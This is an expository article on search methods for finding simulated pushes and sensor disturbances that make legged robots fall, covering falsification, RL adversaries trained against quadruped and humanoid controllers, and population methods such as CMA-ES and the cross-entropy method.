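# Search algorithms for finding disturbances that make legged robots fall

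## The search problem: disturbances, falls and simulated trials

A legged robot's controller is a program that reads the robot's sensors and sets its joint motors tens or hundreds of times a second. Some controllers solve equations for the robot's motion as it walks. Many newer ones are neural networks that engineers train by trial and error in a physics simulator. With either kind, a push can make the robot fall. Engineers do most of their testing for such pushes in simulation, where a fall uses only computing time, because knocking over a real humanoid damages it and covers few cases.

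Engineers testing a robot in simulation still have to choose which pushes to try. A robot that withstands a thousand pushes may still fall from a weaker one that lands just as its left foot leaves the ground. Search algorithms use the outcomes of earlier simulated pushes to choose later ones, in the hope of finding falls that a fixed list of tests would miss. The idea is older than its use on walking robots, and engineers have also applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) reviewed the methods in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* and stated the problem in a general form that applies to legged robots with little change.

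### Stating the problem

The controller under test is the program whose failures the search is looking for, and it stays fixed throughout the search. A disturbance is anything the search imposes on the robot or its signals, most often an external push but sometimes a false sensor reading. A trial is one simulated run of the controller under one disturbance, which reinforcement learning papers call a rollout or an episode. The simulation budget is the number of trials or simulator steps that a search may use.

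Here $x$ is the disturbance and $f(x)$ is the robot's motion in the resulting trial. Corso and colleagues hold the controller and its surroundings fixed, so the outcome depends only on the disturbance. Many simulators also draw sensor noise or floor friction at random. The search must then either fix the random seed or average the results of several trials for each disturbance, which multiplies the number of trials needed.

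The search may pick only from a set $X$ of allowed disturbances. The boundary of this set, called the disturbance limit, is the largest disturbance that counts as fair, and usually also the fastest change in it. Without a limit the problem is trivial. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on the walking controllers of a four-legged robot, gives the example of a 10,000 N force on a 50 kg robot, which would reveal nothing useful about the controller. Its simplest experiment capped the push at 100 N on each horizontal axis. Another let each imposed value change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02 s step, so a force needed at least 0.2 s to build from zero to full strength. Such limits are judgements about what a robot meets in use, and changing them changes which falls the search finds.

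The fall test is the rule that decides whether a trial counts as a fall. In *ADP*, a study of push recovery on the Unitree G1 humanoid (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a trial ends in a fall if the robot's torso touches something, its base drops below 0.30 m, or its body pitches or rolls past about 53°. The rule applies as soon as the robot crosses a limit, so a robot that tilts to 54° counts as fallen even if it might have recovered.

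The basic task, called falsification, is to find any $x$ in $X$ for which $f(x)$ meets the fall test. Corso and colleagues also describe two harder tasks, which are to find the most likely disturbance that causes a failure and to estimate the overall probability of failure. Both require a model of how often each disturbance occurs in the world, and little such data exists for shoves to a humanoid. Most work on legged robots is therefore limited to falsification under a disturbance limit. Another difficulty is that some falls may occur only in the simulator.

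### A score to climb

If each trial recorded only whether the robot fell, nearly every early trial against a good controller would give the same result, "stayed up". A push that left the robot on one foot with its trunk at 45° would score the same as one that barely moved it. Until the first fall, no search algorithm using only these results would have a basis for trying more pushes like the one that nearly toppled the robot.

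The remedy is a search score $J(x)$, a graded number that measures how near a trial came to a fall. Falsification then becomes an optimization problem:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} J(x)$$

Corso and colleagues instead write the problem as minimizing an objective function whose value crosses a set threshold exactly when the system fails. For aircraft, this is usually the miss distance, the gap between two planes at their closest approach. For a walking robot, the simplest counterpart is the peak tilt of the trunk. A push that tips the robot to 20° ranks as closer to a fall than one that tips it to 8°, so the search can move toward pushes that tip the robot further.

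A score that matches a fall test with several clauses takes more care. The height and tilt clauses of the *ADP* rule, for instance, give

$$J(x) = \max_{t}\,\max\left(\frac{0.30 - h_t}{0.30},\ \frac{g_t - 0.8}{0.8}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the height of the base in metres at time $t$, and $g_t$ is the larger horizontal component, in the robot's own frame, of the direction of gravity: 0 when the robot is upright, and 0.8 at a tilt of about 53°. The score passes zero exactly when the robot crosses one of the two thresholds. (Torso contact is itself a yes-or-no event; the height of the torso above the floor could stand in for it.) Researchers who specify safety properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, call this kind of signed margin "robustness". Corso and colleagues warn of two troubles with it. Whichever variable has the larger numbers can drown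 out the others, which is why the formula divides each margin by its threshold, and the score has kinks wherever the worst clause changes from one to another. The kinks matter most to methods that follow slopes.

A graded score can also steer the search away from falls. Some controllers absorb a hard push by bowing deeply at the hips, so a search that maximizes tilt may use up its trials on deep, safe bows. The designer can add terms to the score to steer the search elsewhere. One option in the survey is a bonus for likely disturbances, which for a humanoid would favour a plausible shove from a passer-by over one at the edge of the limit.

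### One humanoid, three kinds of push

The example from here on is a simulated humanoid that walks forward for 4 s while being pushed horizontally on the trunk. The search algorithm chooses the push, which can be described in three ways.

The simplest disturbance is a single push with four parameters: direction, timing, size and duration. Ten values of each make 10,000 combinations, few enough for a modern simulator to run them all. But a grid that coarse could still miss a brief part of the stride when the robot is vulnerable.

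A force sequence gives the search more freedom. If the force can change 50 times a second, on a forward axis and a sideways axis, then 4 s of pushing takes 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 numbers. Any single push can be written as such a sequence, apart from some rounding of its timing. The sequence can also pull the robot one way, wait for it to step, and shove it the other way while the foot is in the air. But even if each number can take only two values, there are about 10<sup>120</sup> sequences, far too many for a grid search. Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to black-box safety validation, also says that going from one disturbance to a sequence makes the problem much harder.

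The last option is an adversary policy, a neural network that receives the robot's state at every step and outputs a force. The search adjusts the network's weights, and even a small network, with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and two outputs, has about 30,000. If the simulator is deterministic and the robot always starts in the same pose, a fixed sequence can cause any fall that the policy can, because the policy's forces can be recorded and replayed. The policy has an advantage when the start varies. A fixed sequence that trips the robot on its left foot may do nothing if the robot begins half a stride later, but a policy can delay its push until the robot is on its left foot.

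This choice goes a long way towards settling which algorithm is practical:

- Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical prediction of a trial's outcome, to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one, as Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do. It is at home with the four-number push; in its standard form it struggles with 400 numbers, because a few hundred trials say little about so large a space.
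- Population methods, chiefly CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and the cross-entropy method, draw a batch of disturbances, score them, and shift the next batch towards the best. They need nothing from the simulator except the score, and with a larger budget they can work on the full sequence.
- Gradient methods use a differentiable simulator, one that can compute how the score would change with each force, and move all the forces uphill together. One backward pass through the trial yields all 400 slopes, where nudging each number in turn would take 400 extra trials, but the controller under test has to be differentiable as well.
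- Reinforcement learning trains the adversary policy by rewarding it for bringing the robot closer to a fall, and it needs the robot's state at every step as well as the score.

The pairing is loose. A population method can tune the weights of a small policy, and a designer can shrink the force sequence by specifying, say, ten points on each axis and drawing a smooth curve through them. The search then has only 20 numbers to set, but it cannot find falls that need the force to change more sharply than the curve allows.

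### The push tests in current use

Papers that introduce a humanoid controller usually test it with a short series of pushes, and a search has to find something that these tests miss. In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) pushed their simulated robot in eight horizontal directions, 45° apart, using a steady force in one experiment and a one-second force in another. They raised the force until the robot lost its stability, which gave a threshold for each direction. They also showed their controller recovering from pushes of 250 N lasting 0.2 s, both along the line of travel and across it.

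Lee and colleagues instantaneously changed the velocity of the robot's base by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m/s and in four directions, giving 28 combinations. Their main measure is the largest impulse at which the success rate, averaged over the directions, stays above 80%. Their controller reached 115.5 N·s and the best alternative reached 99 N·s, a difference of one velocity step. But at 3.0 m/s, which corresponds to 99 N·s, the alternative stayed up in only 73.4% of trials, so it should have scored lower under the 80% rule. The success rates are consistent with 128 trials per controller, a small enough sample that the mismatch may be due to chance.

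In *HANDOFF*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) pushed their robot at random intervals of 1 to 3 s, changing its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s on each horizontal axis. All variants of their controller stayed upright when the pushes were four times as large. When the pushes were six times as large, the rate of staying upright ranged from 41% to 95%, depending on the variant.

All three groups used the Unitree G1, which allows a rough comparison. Force times duration equals mass times change of velocity, and the figures in *ADP* imply a mass of 33 kg. The 250 N, 0.2 s push in *HAFO* therefore changes the robot's velocity by about 1.5 m/s, the lowest value in the *ADP* sweep, while the largest pushes in *HANDOFF* reach 3 m/s on each axis. This conversion somewhat overstates how hard the *HAFO* push is to withstand, because the robot can begin to step while the force is still acting.

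Other tests are similar. *ADAPT* (2026) applies forces to the torso from different horizontal directions and at different walking speeds. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents design controllers, pushes a simulated humanoid with a force of 75 N across 16 random seeds.

Such tests are meant to rank controllers, and they seem adequate when the differences are large. Shi and colleagues object that fixed settings cover very little of what a robot can meet, and the test details support this. Neither *HAFO* nor *ADP* reports varying when in the stride the push lands, and *HANDOFF* leaves the timing to chance. A search has little to add at push sizes that already cause falls in these tests. It is worth running for smaller pushes, such as the fourfold pushes in *HANDOFF*, where every variant stayed up and nobody knows whether a better-timed push of the same size would have toppled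 one.

### What random testing can establish

The simplest alternative to a search algorithm is to draw disturbances at random within the limit. If each draw has probability $p$ of causing a fall, the first fall takes $1/p$ trials on average, or 1,000 trials if one random push in a thousand causes a fall. The actual number varies a good deal around that average. The chance of seeing no fall in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is still 37% after 1,000 trials in this example.

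If none of $n$ trials ends in a fall, setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ in the same formula and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the fall probability of roughly $3/n$. The bound is about 0.3% for a thousand trials but 17% for sixteen, the number of seeds in *ControlHarbor*.

Random testing is stronger than it looks when simulation takes little compute. Yang and colleagues train on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and collect about 98,000 steps per training update, for up to 30,000 updates. A million 4 s trials at 50 steps a second would use about 7% as many steps as the full training run. If none of those trials ended in a fall, the bound on the probability of a fall would drop to three in a million. A search algorithm for the four-number push is therefore worth using only if it improves on random testing at this scale.

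The bound covers only disturbances drawn from the same distribution as those in the test, and random force sequences usually have a weak net effect. If the force on one axis takes a new random value between −100 and 100 N at each of the 200 time steps in a 4 s trial, the pushes mostly cancel. The total impulse is typically about 16 N·s, enough to change the speed of a 33 kg robot by half a metre per second. A steady 100 N in one direction over the same 4 s delivers 400 N·s. Random draws will practically never produce a sequence that keeps pushing one way or reverses in time with the robot's steps, though both are within the disturbance limit. Random pushes that change more slowly cancel less, but they can still miss the sequences that cause falls. On the four-legged robot of Shi and colleagues, standard random push tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary with the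 same force limit made the robot fall every time.

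## Training an adversary by reinforcement learning

A robot that withstands any single shove may still fall after two weaker ones if the second lands before it has recovered from the first. To find such a fall, a search has to choose each force based on how the robot responded to the previous one. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it trains a network by trial and error to choose an action at each step based on its observations.

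Reinforcement learning also gets more information out of each trial than methods that receive only one score for the whole trial, which can't identify which of 200 forces did the damage. The learner receives a reward at every step, so it can distinguish the force that tipped the robot from the ones that had no effect.

### The adversary's decision process

At step $t$ the robot is in state $s_t$. The controller under test, $\pi$, sets the joint motors, the adversary policy $\nu_\theta$ chooses a disturbance $d_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both:

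$$d_t \sim \nu_\theta(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t),\ d_t\big)$$

Training changes the adversary's weights $\theta$ and leaves the controller $\pi$ frozen. The controller is then effectively part of the physics, and the search becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one learner. The designer must be able to run the controller but doesn't need access to its internals.

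The adversary usually observes everything the controller senses. It can also observe quantities the controller doesn't sense, such as the robot's true velocity, because the adversary never has to run on a real robot. Its actions are the disturbances. For the simulated humanoid with pushes on its trunk, each action consists of a forward force and a sideways force, which the simulator clips to the disturbance limit. The designer defines the reward $r_t$, and training maximizes its expected discounted sum, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

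The usual training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It runs a batch of trials with the current adversary, which picks its forces with some randomness so that different ones get a try. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward normally follows from each state. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went after force $d_t$ than the critic's estimate. PPO then adjusts the weights to maximize

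$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\nu_\theta(d_t \mid s_t)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(d_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of choosing that force divided by the old one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, PPO's objective stops increasing once a successful force becomes 20% more likely than it was before the round, which keeps a few lucky trials from changing the policy drastically. The adversary then runs a new batch of trials, and the policy is updated again.

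The critic allows the adversary to learn timing. Suppose that a sideways push while the robot's left foot is in the air tends to cause a fall half a second later. After enough trials, the critic assigns a high value to the off-balance state just after the push. The push then has a large advantage as soon as it produces that state, even in trials where the robot recovers.

### Attacks on the ANYmal quadruped

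Shi and colleagues trained adversaries of this kind against ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their first target was a deliberately simple controller, a small neural network that walks without sensing the terrain. The adversary received the same 48 numbers as the controller, among them the joint angles, the body's velocity and the direction of gravity, and set the horizontal force on the robot's body at every control step, up to 100 N on each axis. It maximized

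$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The first term is the alive penalty, a reward of −1 for every step on which the robot has not yet failed. With a discount of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, it totals about −39 if the robot falls after 1 s, −87 if it falls after 4 s, and −100 if it never falls. The adversary therefore does best by causing a fall early.

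The alive penalty alone has the weakness of a yes-or-no fall test: until the first fall, every trial gets the same total. The auxiliary reward gives the adversary something to climb in the meantime:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}} \sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right)$$

The number $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over. The body's roll and pitch rates are $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$, and the last sum adds up how far each joint's torque $\tau_j$ exceeds a soft limit. The term in the objective with the coefficient $\lambda$ is a penalty that makes the attack smoother.

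Shi and colleagues compared this adversary with four standard push tests on flat ground. The first test applied a random constant force. The second applied random forces once every 2 s (0.5 Hz), and the third applied the maximum force in random directions at the same rate. The fourth applied a random force for 0.2 s. These tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused a fall every time.

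Weaker forces cannot explain the difference, because one of the tests used the full force. Unlike the adversary, the tests did not respond to the robot's state. The comparison also favours the adversary because it could change its force at every control step, and because 1,000 random trials are far fewer than a reinforcement learner uses in training.

The controller was also easy to make fall because its designers had not trained it against random pushes. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. A new adversary with the same 100 N limit still made it fall. To compare the two controllers, they lowered the maximum force until each stayed up against its adversary, and the one trained with random pushes withstood larger forces. This measure is like the push thresholds in *HAFO*, except that it uses a learned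 attack instead of a steady push. It can only overestimate what a controller withstands, because a better adversary might succeed with less force.

One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to make the simple controller fall in simulation. They used a joystick that could push the body with up to 100 N per axis and override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the system, and three succeeded. To make the comparison fairer, the adversary could not observe the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It brought the robot down in 1.38 s on average, compared with 4.0 s for the fastest of the three volunteers. It also made the robot roll over faster, at 5.0 rad/s compared with at most 2.8 rad/s for the volunteers. Five minutes is little practice compared with the adversary's training, so the comparison is better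 evidence of the limits of quick manual testing than of what an expert could do with a week.

### A harder target

The second target was a controller that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. It senses the terrain and rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three kinds of small disturbance: forces of up to 15 N on the feet, errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and changes of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s in the commanded speed and turning rate. No single kind made the robot fall, but any combination of two or all three did. An attack that used only the commands and the orientation errors also destabilized the real robot.

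On stairs, the adversary first used the commands to turn the robot and bring it to the edge of a step, then made it fall there. It did not turn the robot this way on flat ground. The turn does no harm in itself, so a search that scored each disturbance by its immediate effect would not favor it.

The method does not require the controller to be a neural network. Shi and colleagues also made a Unitree A1 quadruped's model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves equations for the robot's future motion, fail in simulation. They did not attack the 208 terrain heights that the competition controller receives at each step, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may not be the best way to generate that many false readings.

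### Why the forces flip, and how to smooth them

Without the smoothness penalty, the adversary tended to switch rapidly between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and a short calculation explains it. Over a single step of 0.02 s, the change in the robot's state is nearly proportional to the force, say $B d_t$ for some matrix $B$. If $V(s)$ is the reward that the adversary can expect from state $s$, then

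$$V(s + B d) \approx V(s) + \nabla V(s)^{\top} B\, d$$

This expression is linear in $d$, so its maximum lies at the edge of the allowed range. Each component of the best force is $+100$ N or $-100$ N, depending on the sign of the matching component of $B^{\top}\nabla V$. When the robot's swaying reverses that sign, the force jumps from one limit to the other, and the reward has no penalty for this jump.

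The penalty works by limiting how sharply the network's output can depend on its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For a fully connected network whose activation functions never magnify a difference, such as the common ReLU, the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound:

$$\|\nu_\theta(s) - \nu_\theta(s')\|_\infty \ \le\ \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty \cdot \|s - s'\|_\infty$$

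The norm $\|\theta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron of layer $i$. If the output runs from −1 to 1, a network that reverses it completely between two states differing by at most 0.1 in every input must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. Penalising the product of these norms during training discourages such abrupt changes, so the output tends to change gradually as the robot moves. Shi and colleagues found that the smoothed attacks also made the controller fail.

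The bound restricts how much the force can differ between states, so the force can still change sharply over time if the state does. When a foot hits the ground, the joint velocities can change a great deal within a single time step, and the force may change with them. The experiments on the competition controller use a separate limit, a tenth of the maximum force per time step, which is stricter in this respect.

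Smooth attacks are also more realistic for some disturbances than for others. Shi and colleagues justify the smoothness penalty with motion-capture measurements of orientation errors, which drift rather than flip back and forth. The measurements are good evidence that the penalty suits orientation errors, but pushes can be abrupt. A collision with a door can reach full force in a few hundredths of a second, so a search that allows only gradual forces will miss falls that need a sudden one.

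### Why "minimize the robot's reward" need not mean "make it fall"

The obvious reward for an adversary is the controller's own training reward with the sign reversed. Every walking controller trained by reinforcement learning already has one, and it saves the designer from inventing another. Shi and colleagues tested this option along with several reduced versions of their own reward:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it converged | Did the robot fall? |
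|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negated locomotion reward | 320 | No |
| No alive penalty | 280 | No |
| No orientation and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The two adversaries that failed converged in about the same time as the successful one, but on behaviour that scored well without making the robot fall.

A walking reward typically includes credit for matching the commanded speed and lifting the feet properly, and deductions for high torque. An adversary can reduce the total by making the robot walk slowly and strain its joints. Suppose a badly disturbed robot gets −0.5 per step. An adversary that receives the negative of the robot's reward gains 0.5 per step, or 100 over the next 200 steps if the robot stays up. If the robot falls, the trial ends and the adversary gets 0 for those steps. The adversary therefore earns more by keeping the robot on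 its feet and walking badly, which is how Shi and colleagues explain the failure.

This result depends on the sign of the disturbed robot's reward per step. If the robot still received +0.5 per step, the adversary would lose 100 by letting it walk on, and a fall would be the adversary's best outcome. The negated reward can therefore work well on one robot and fail on another, even with the same physics and disturbance limit.

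Removing the alive penalty creates a similar problem. The shaking and torque terms are never negative, so the adversary can keep collecting reward from them until the robot falls. Keeping the penalty may not solve this, because the torque term can outweigh it. In a later set of runs, the weights that produced falls were 1 for the alive penalty and 5 for torque. At those weights, a single joint 20% over its limit adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the reward, which cancels the penalty for that step. An adversary that could hold two joints at that level would gain reward by keeping the robot upright.

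The last two rows of the table show that the adversary still found falls without some of the auxiliary terms, but took about three times as many iterations. Surprisingly, the torque term helped as much as the tilt and shaking terms, even though high torque isn't a fall. This may be because a joint already at its limit has no torque left for a recovery step, so high torque is an early sign that the robot is vulnerable. However, the table gives only one figure per setting, and training runs vary, so the difference between 650 and 720 iterations may be due to chance.

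### From robust training to selective attacks

The negated reward comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which used an adversary to train better controllers rather than to find disturbances that cause falls. The method draws on H-infinity control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance, and on earlier work that brought this approach into reinforcement learning. It trains the controller for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against the fixed controller, and repeats. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the adversary receives the controller's reward with the opposite sign.

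They tested it on simple simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker confined to a plane, with forces applied to the feet. The negated reward suits these two tasks better than it suited ANYmal because their standard versions give the robot a bonus for each time step it stays up, so a fall takes away much of its reward.

Pinto and colleagues froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. This is the search problem in its present form, although they used it only to measure robustness. They also looked at what the adversaries had learned. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel when the cart was moving quickly and the pole was vertical. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could slow down to keep the pole upright. Choosing the direction this way requires taking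 the cart's speed into account, which a fixed list of pushes does not do.

Doubts about the zero-sum reward arose well before the work on ANYmal. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained driving controllers in several ways, froze them, and then trained new adversaries to disturb their steering and acceleration. Controllers trained in a zero-sum game scored about the same as those trained without an adversary. The best controller trained in a non-zero-sum game had no collisions.

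Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, brought the approach to quadrupeds and added a price for force. At each step their adversary receives

$$C(s_t) - \eta\,\|d_t\|$$

where $C$ is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the one the robot obtained, and $\eta$ is the price per newton. The task reward covers following commands, staying level and keeping the body at the right height. It leaves out the terms for smooth motion and joint strain, so straining the joints does not directly increase the adversary's reward. The price discourages force that does little harm. The controller trains under a matching constraint, which keeps the harm below $\eta$ times the force. When Long and colleagues removed that constraint, adversarial training produced a controller that failed immediately on every terrain.

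They then froze four trained controllers and trained a new adversary against each for 500 epochs, with forces of up to 100 N. Three of the controllers failed at the first attack, including one that had trained with random forces of the same size. The fourth, trained with the full method, withstood repeated attacks. Their reward is less suited to finding falls, because Long and colleagues wanted disturbances that destabilize the robot but still let it recover, which teach a controller the most. If a trial ends when the robot falls, the adversary stops collecting $C$, the same problem that arises when the alive penalty is missing.

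Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, moved to the Unitree G1 and priced time instead of force. At each step their adversary chooses a disturbance and also a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if it attacks on that step and 0 if it does nothing. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\hat{R}_t - \lambda b_t\big)\right]$$

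The multiplier $\lambda$ is now the price of attacking for one step, and replaces a fixed limit on the number of attacks. The reward $\hat{R}_t$ measures only stability:

$$\hat{R}_t = c_1\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2\,(\theta_r^2 + \theta_p^2) + c_3\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_4\,v_z^2$$

The adversary's reward includes terms for falling, roll and pitch angles, roll and pitch rates, and the body's vertical speed. Training also rewards the adversary for lowering the controller's expected reward. This negated reward failed on ANYmal, but here it only supplements an explicit reward for falls.

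With this objective, an attack is worth making only if it raises the expected reward by more than $\lambda$, so the adversary attacks mainly when the robot is vulnerable. In one trial, it did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then attacked briefly as the robot began to climb stairs, and the robot fell. It attacked on a larger share of steps when the terrain was more difficult. Such targeted attacks are more useful to an engineer than continuous interference because they show which part of the motion needs work. However, the penalty for attacking does not depend on the size of the disturbance, so the adversary has no reason to use less than the maximum when it attacks. Zhang and colleagues partly limit this by using the same smoothness penalty as Shi and colleagues.

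Zhang and colleagues' adversary alters the controller's sensor readings and outputs, the joints' stiffness and damping settings, and the torques, rather than pushing the robot. They compared it with random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes on three versions of the controller. They defined success as the robot staying up for the whole task.

| Controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
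|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row is the strongest evidence for this family of methods on a humanoid. A controller that looked nearly safe under random testing failed every time against a trained adversary with the same limits. The 95.7% in the last row is harder to interpret. It would be most informative if Zhang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished controller, as Pinto and colleagues did, because a controller can learn to resist one adversary and remain vulnerable to others.

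On the real robot, the controller trained against the adversary completed 85% of its attempts on stairs and 90% on slopes, compared with 45% and 55% for the controller trained with random disturbances. With 20 attempts per terrain, those gaps are large enough to take seriously, but the gap on grass, 95% against 80%, is only three attempts. The adversarially trained controller performed best when $\lambda$, the penalty on the adversary's attacks, was about 0.1. With a lower penalty, the adversary attacked too indiscriminately, and with a much higher one, it attacked too rarely to teach the controller much.

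Two papers from 2026 continue this line. *Taming the Adversary* regulates the adversary through the ratio of the harm it causes to the disturbance it applies, because in zero-sum training the adversary can learn faster than the controller and become so aggressive that training becomes unstable. A search for falls avoids this problem because the controller is not learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* ends by testing each frozen controller against a new adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did. The tests cover four simulated control and locomotion tasks, and the results are performance scores averaged over five random seeds, which do not show how often falls occurred.

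Preset pushes are still used. *SafeMind* (2026), which presents a quadruped controller, includes a 50 N push among its "rare-event and adversarial disturbances" and reports no failures in 200 trials. By the $3/n$ rule, this puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the probability of a fall for pushes like those in the test. But the controllers that failed against Shi's and Zhang's adversaries had also done well under random disturbances, so the result doesn't show whether a trained adversary could make the robot fall with 50 N.

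### How far the reward decides what the search finds

The ablation on ANYmal shows that a change in the reward can turn a successful attack into a failed one, so the search's results may reflect its designer's choices as much as the controller. In other runs by Shi and colleagues, the type of attack also varied with the reward. When they set the orientation, shaking and torque terms to zero and kept only the alive penalty, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its front legs. With a large weight on torque, it overloaded a knee motor. Only the mixture of all the terms made the robot fall. Each run also tends to settle on one attack.

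Reward design affects which falls the search misses, but it doesn't invalidate the falls the search finds. A test separate from the reward determines whether the robot has fallen in simulation.

Nor is the problem unique to reinforcement learning, since every method that climbs a search score can climb the wrong one. But reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because it normally maximizes a sum over steps. A search score such as peak tilt counts one deep lean once. A reward for tilt at every step counts it for as long as it lasts, so an adversary may do better by keeping the robot leaning than by toppling it. One remedy is to reward the change in tilt. If $\Phi(s)$ is the tilt in state $s$, then without discounting the rewards over a trial add up to

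$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The adversary receives a reward signal at every step, but the contributions from intermediate states cancel in the total. It therefore gets a total reward of zero if the robot sways for 4 s and ends upright, and the full reward if the robot ends on the ground.

The objection matters most when an attack fails. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller against their adversary, then tried and failed to train another adversary that could defeat it. They cite this failure, along with tests on the real robot, as evidence that the controller had become more robust. But the adversary with the negated reward also failed, against a controller that another adversary could defeat. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the same reward and training have recently succeeded against a comparable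 controller. Shi and colleagues' method meets this condition because it had defeated the original competition controller. For a new robot with a new reward, an engineer could run a similar check by weakening the controller, for example by delaying its motor commands, and confirming that the adversary can then make the robot fall.

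## Evolving and resampling disturbances with CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method

Population methods need only one score per trial, so they don't require a reward for every time step. They rank the disturbances in each batch by that score and sample the next batch closer to the best ones.

Both methods are appealing for legged robots mainly because they rank disturbances by score. Hansen explains in his tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) that CMA-ES depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every tilt would not change the search. Jumps in the score also have little effect on the search. A foot that clears a step after one push may catch on it after a slightly harder one, and the peak tilt then leaps from 10° to 90°. The slope of the score before the leap does not reveal it to a gradient-based method, but a ranking still puts the harder push first. Control engineers have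 used the same property to keep robots upright. In *On the Benefits of GPU Sample-Based Stochastic Predictive Controllers for Legged Locomotion* (2024), a sampling controller on a simulated quadruped adjusted its stepping frequency during a 40 N push and stayed stable, while a gradient-based controller did not.

The controller under test can be anything that runs in the simulator, including a compiled program whose workings the tester can't inspect. The trials in a batch don't depend on each other, so a simulator that runs 4,096 robots in parallel can score 4,096 pushes in about the time one trial takes.

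The drawbacks are that a single score doesn't show which part of a force sequence destabilized the robot, and that the push can't respond to a stumble the way an adversary policy's can.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

Stulp and Sigaud (2012), in *Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation*, describe the cross-entropy method as a loop that samples $K$ candidates from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, and sorts them by score. It then refits the distribution to the best $K_e$ candidates, called the elites, and samples again.

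Suppose the humanoid receives a push of 100 N for 0.2 s, and the search chooses only the push's direction and timing. Directions are in degrees to the left of straight ahead, so −90° pushes the robot to its right. The search samples its first batch from a Gaussian with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 60° for direction, and a mean of 2.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.6 s for timing. The ten pushes below are invented for illustration.

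| Direction | Time of push | Peak tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 85° | 2.3 s | 31° |
| 60° | 2.6 s | 24° |
| 95° | 1.7 s | 17° |
| −90° | 2.7 s | 14° |
| 40° | 1.4 s | 12° |
| −35° | 1.9 s | 11° |
| −70° | 1.2 s | 9° |
| −15° | 2.2 s | 8° |
| 10° | 2.9 s | 6° |
| 20° | 0.9 s | 5° |

With three elites, the new mean direction is (85 + 60 + 95)/3 = 80°, and the new mean time is 2.2 s. The elites' directions differ from their mean by 5°, −20° and 15°, so the new standard deviation is

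$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2 + 20^2 + 15^2}{3}} \approx 15°$$

The same calculation for timing gives 0.37 s. Most of the next ten pushes will point between 50° and 110° to the left. No push has toppled the robot yet, but this second batch concentrates on the region where earlier pushes came closest to doing so.

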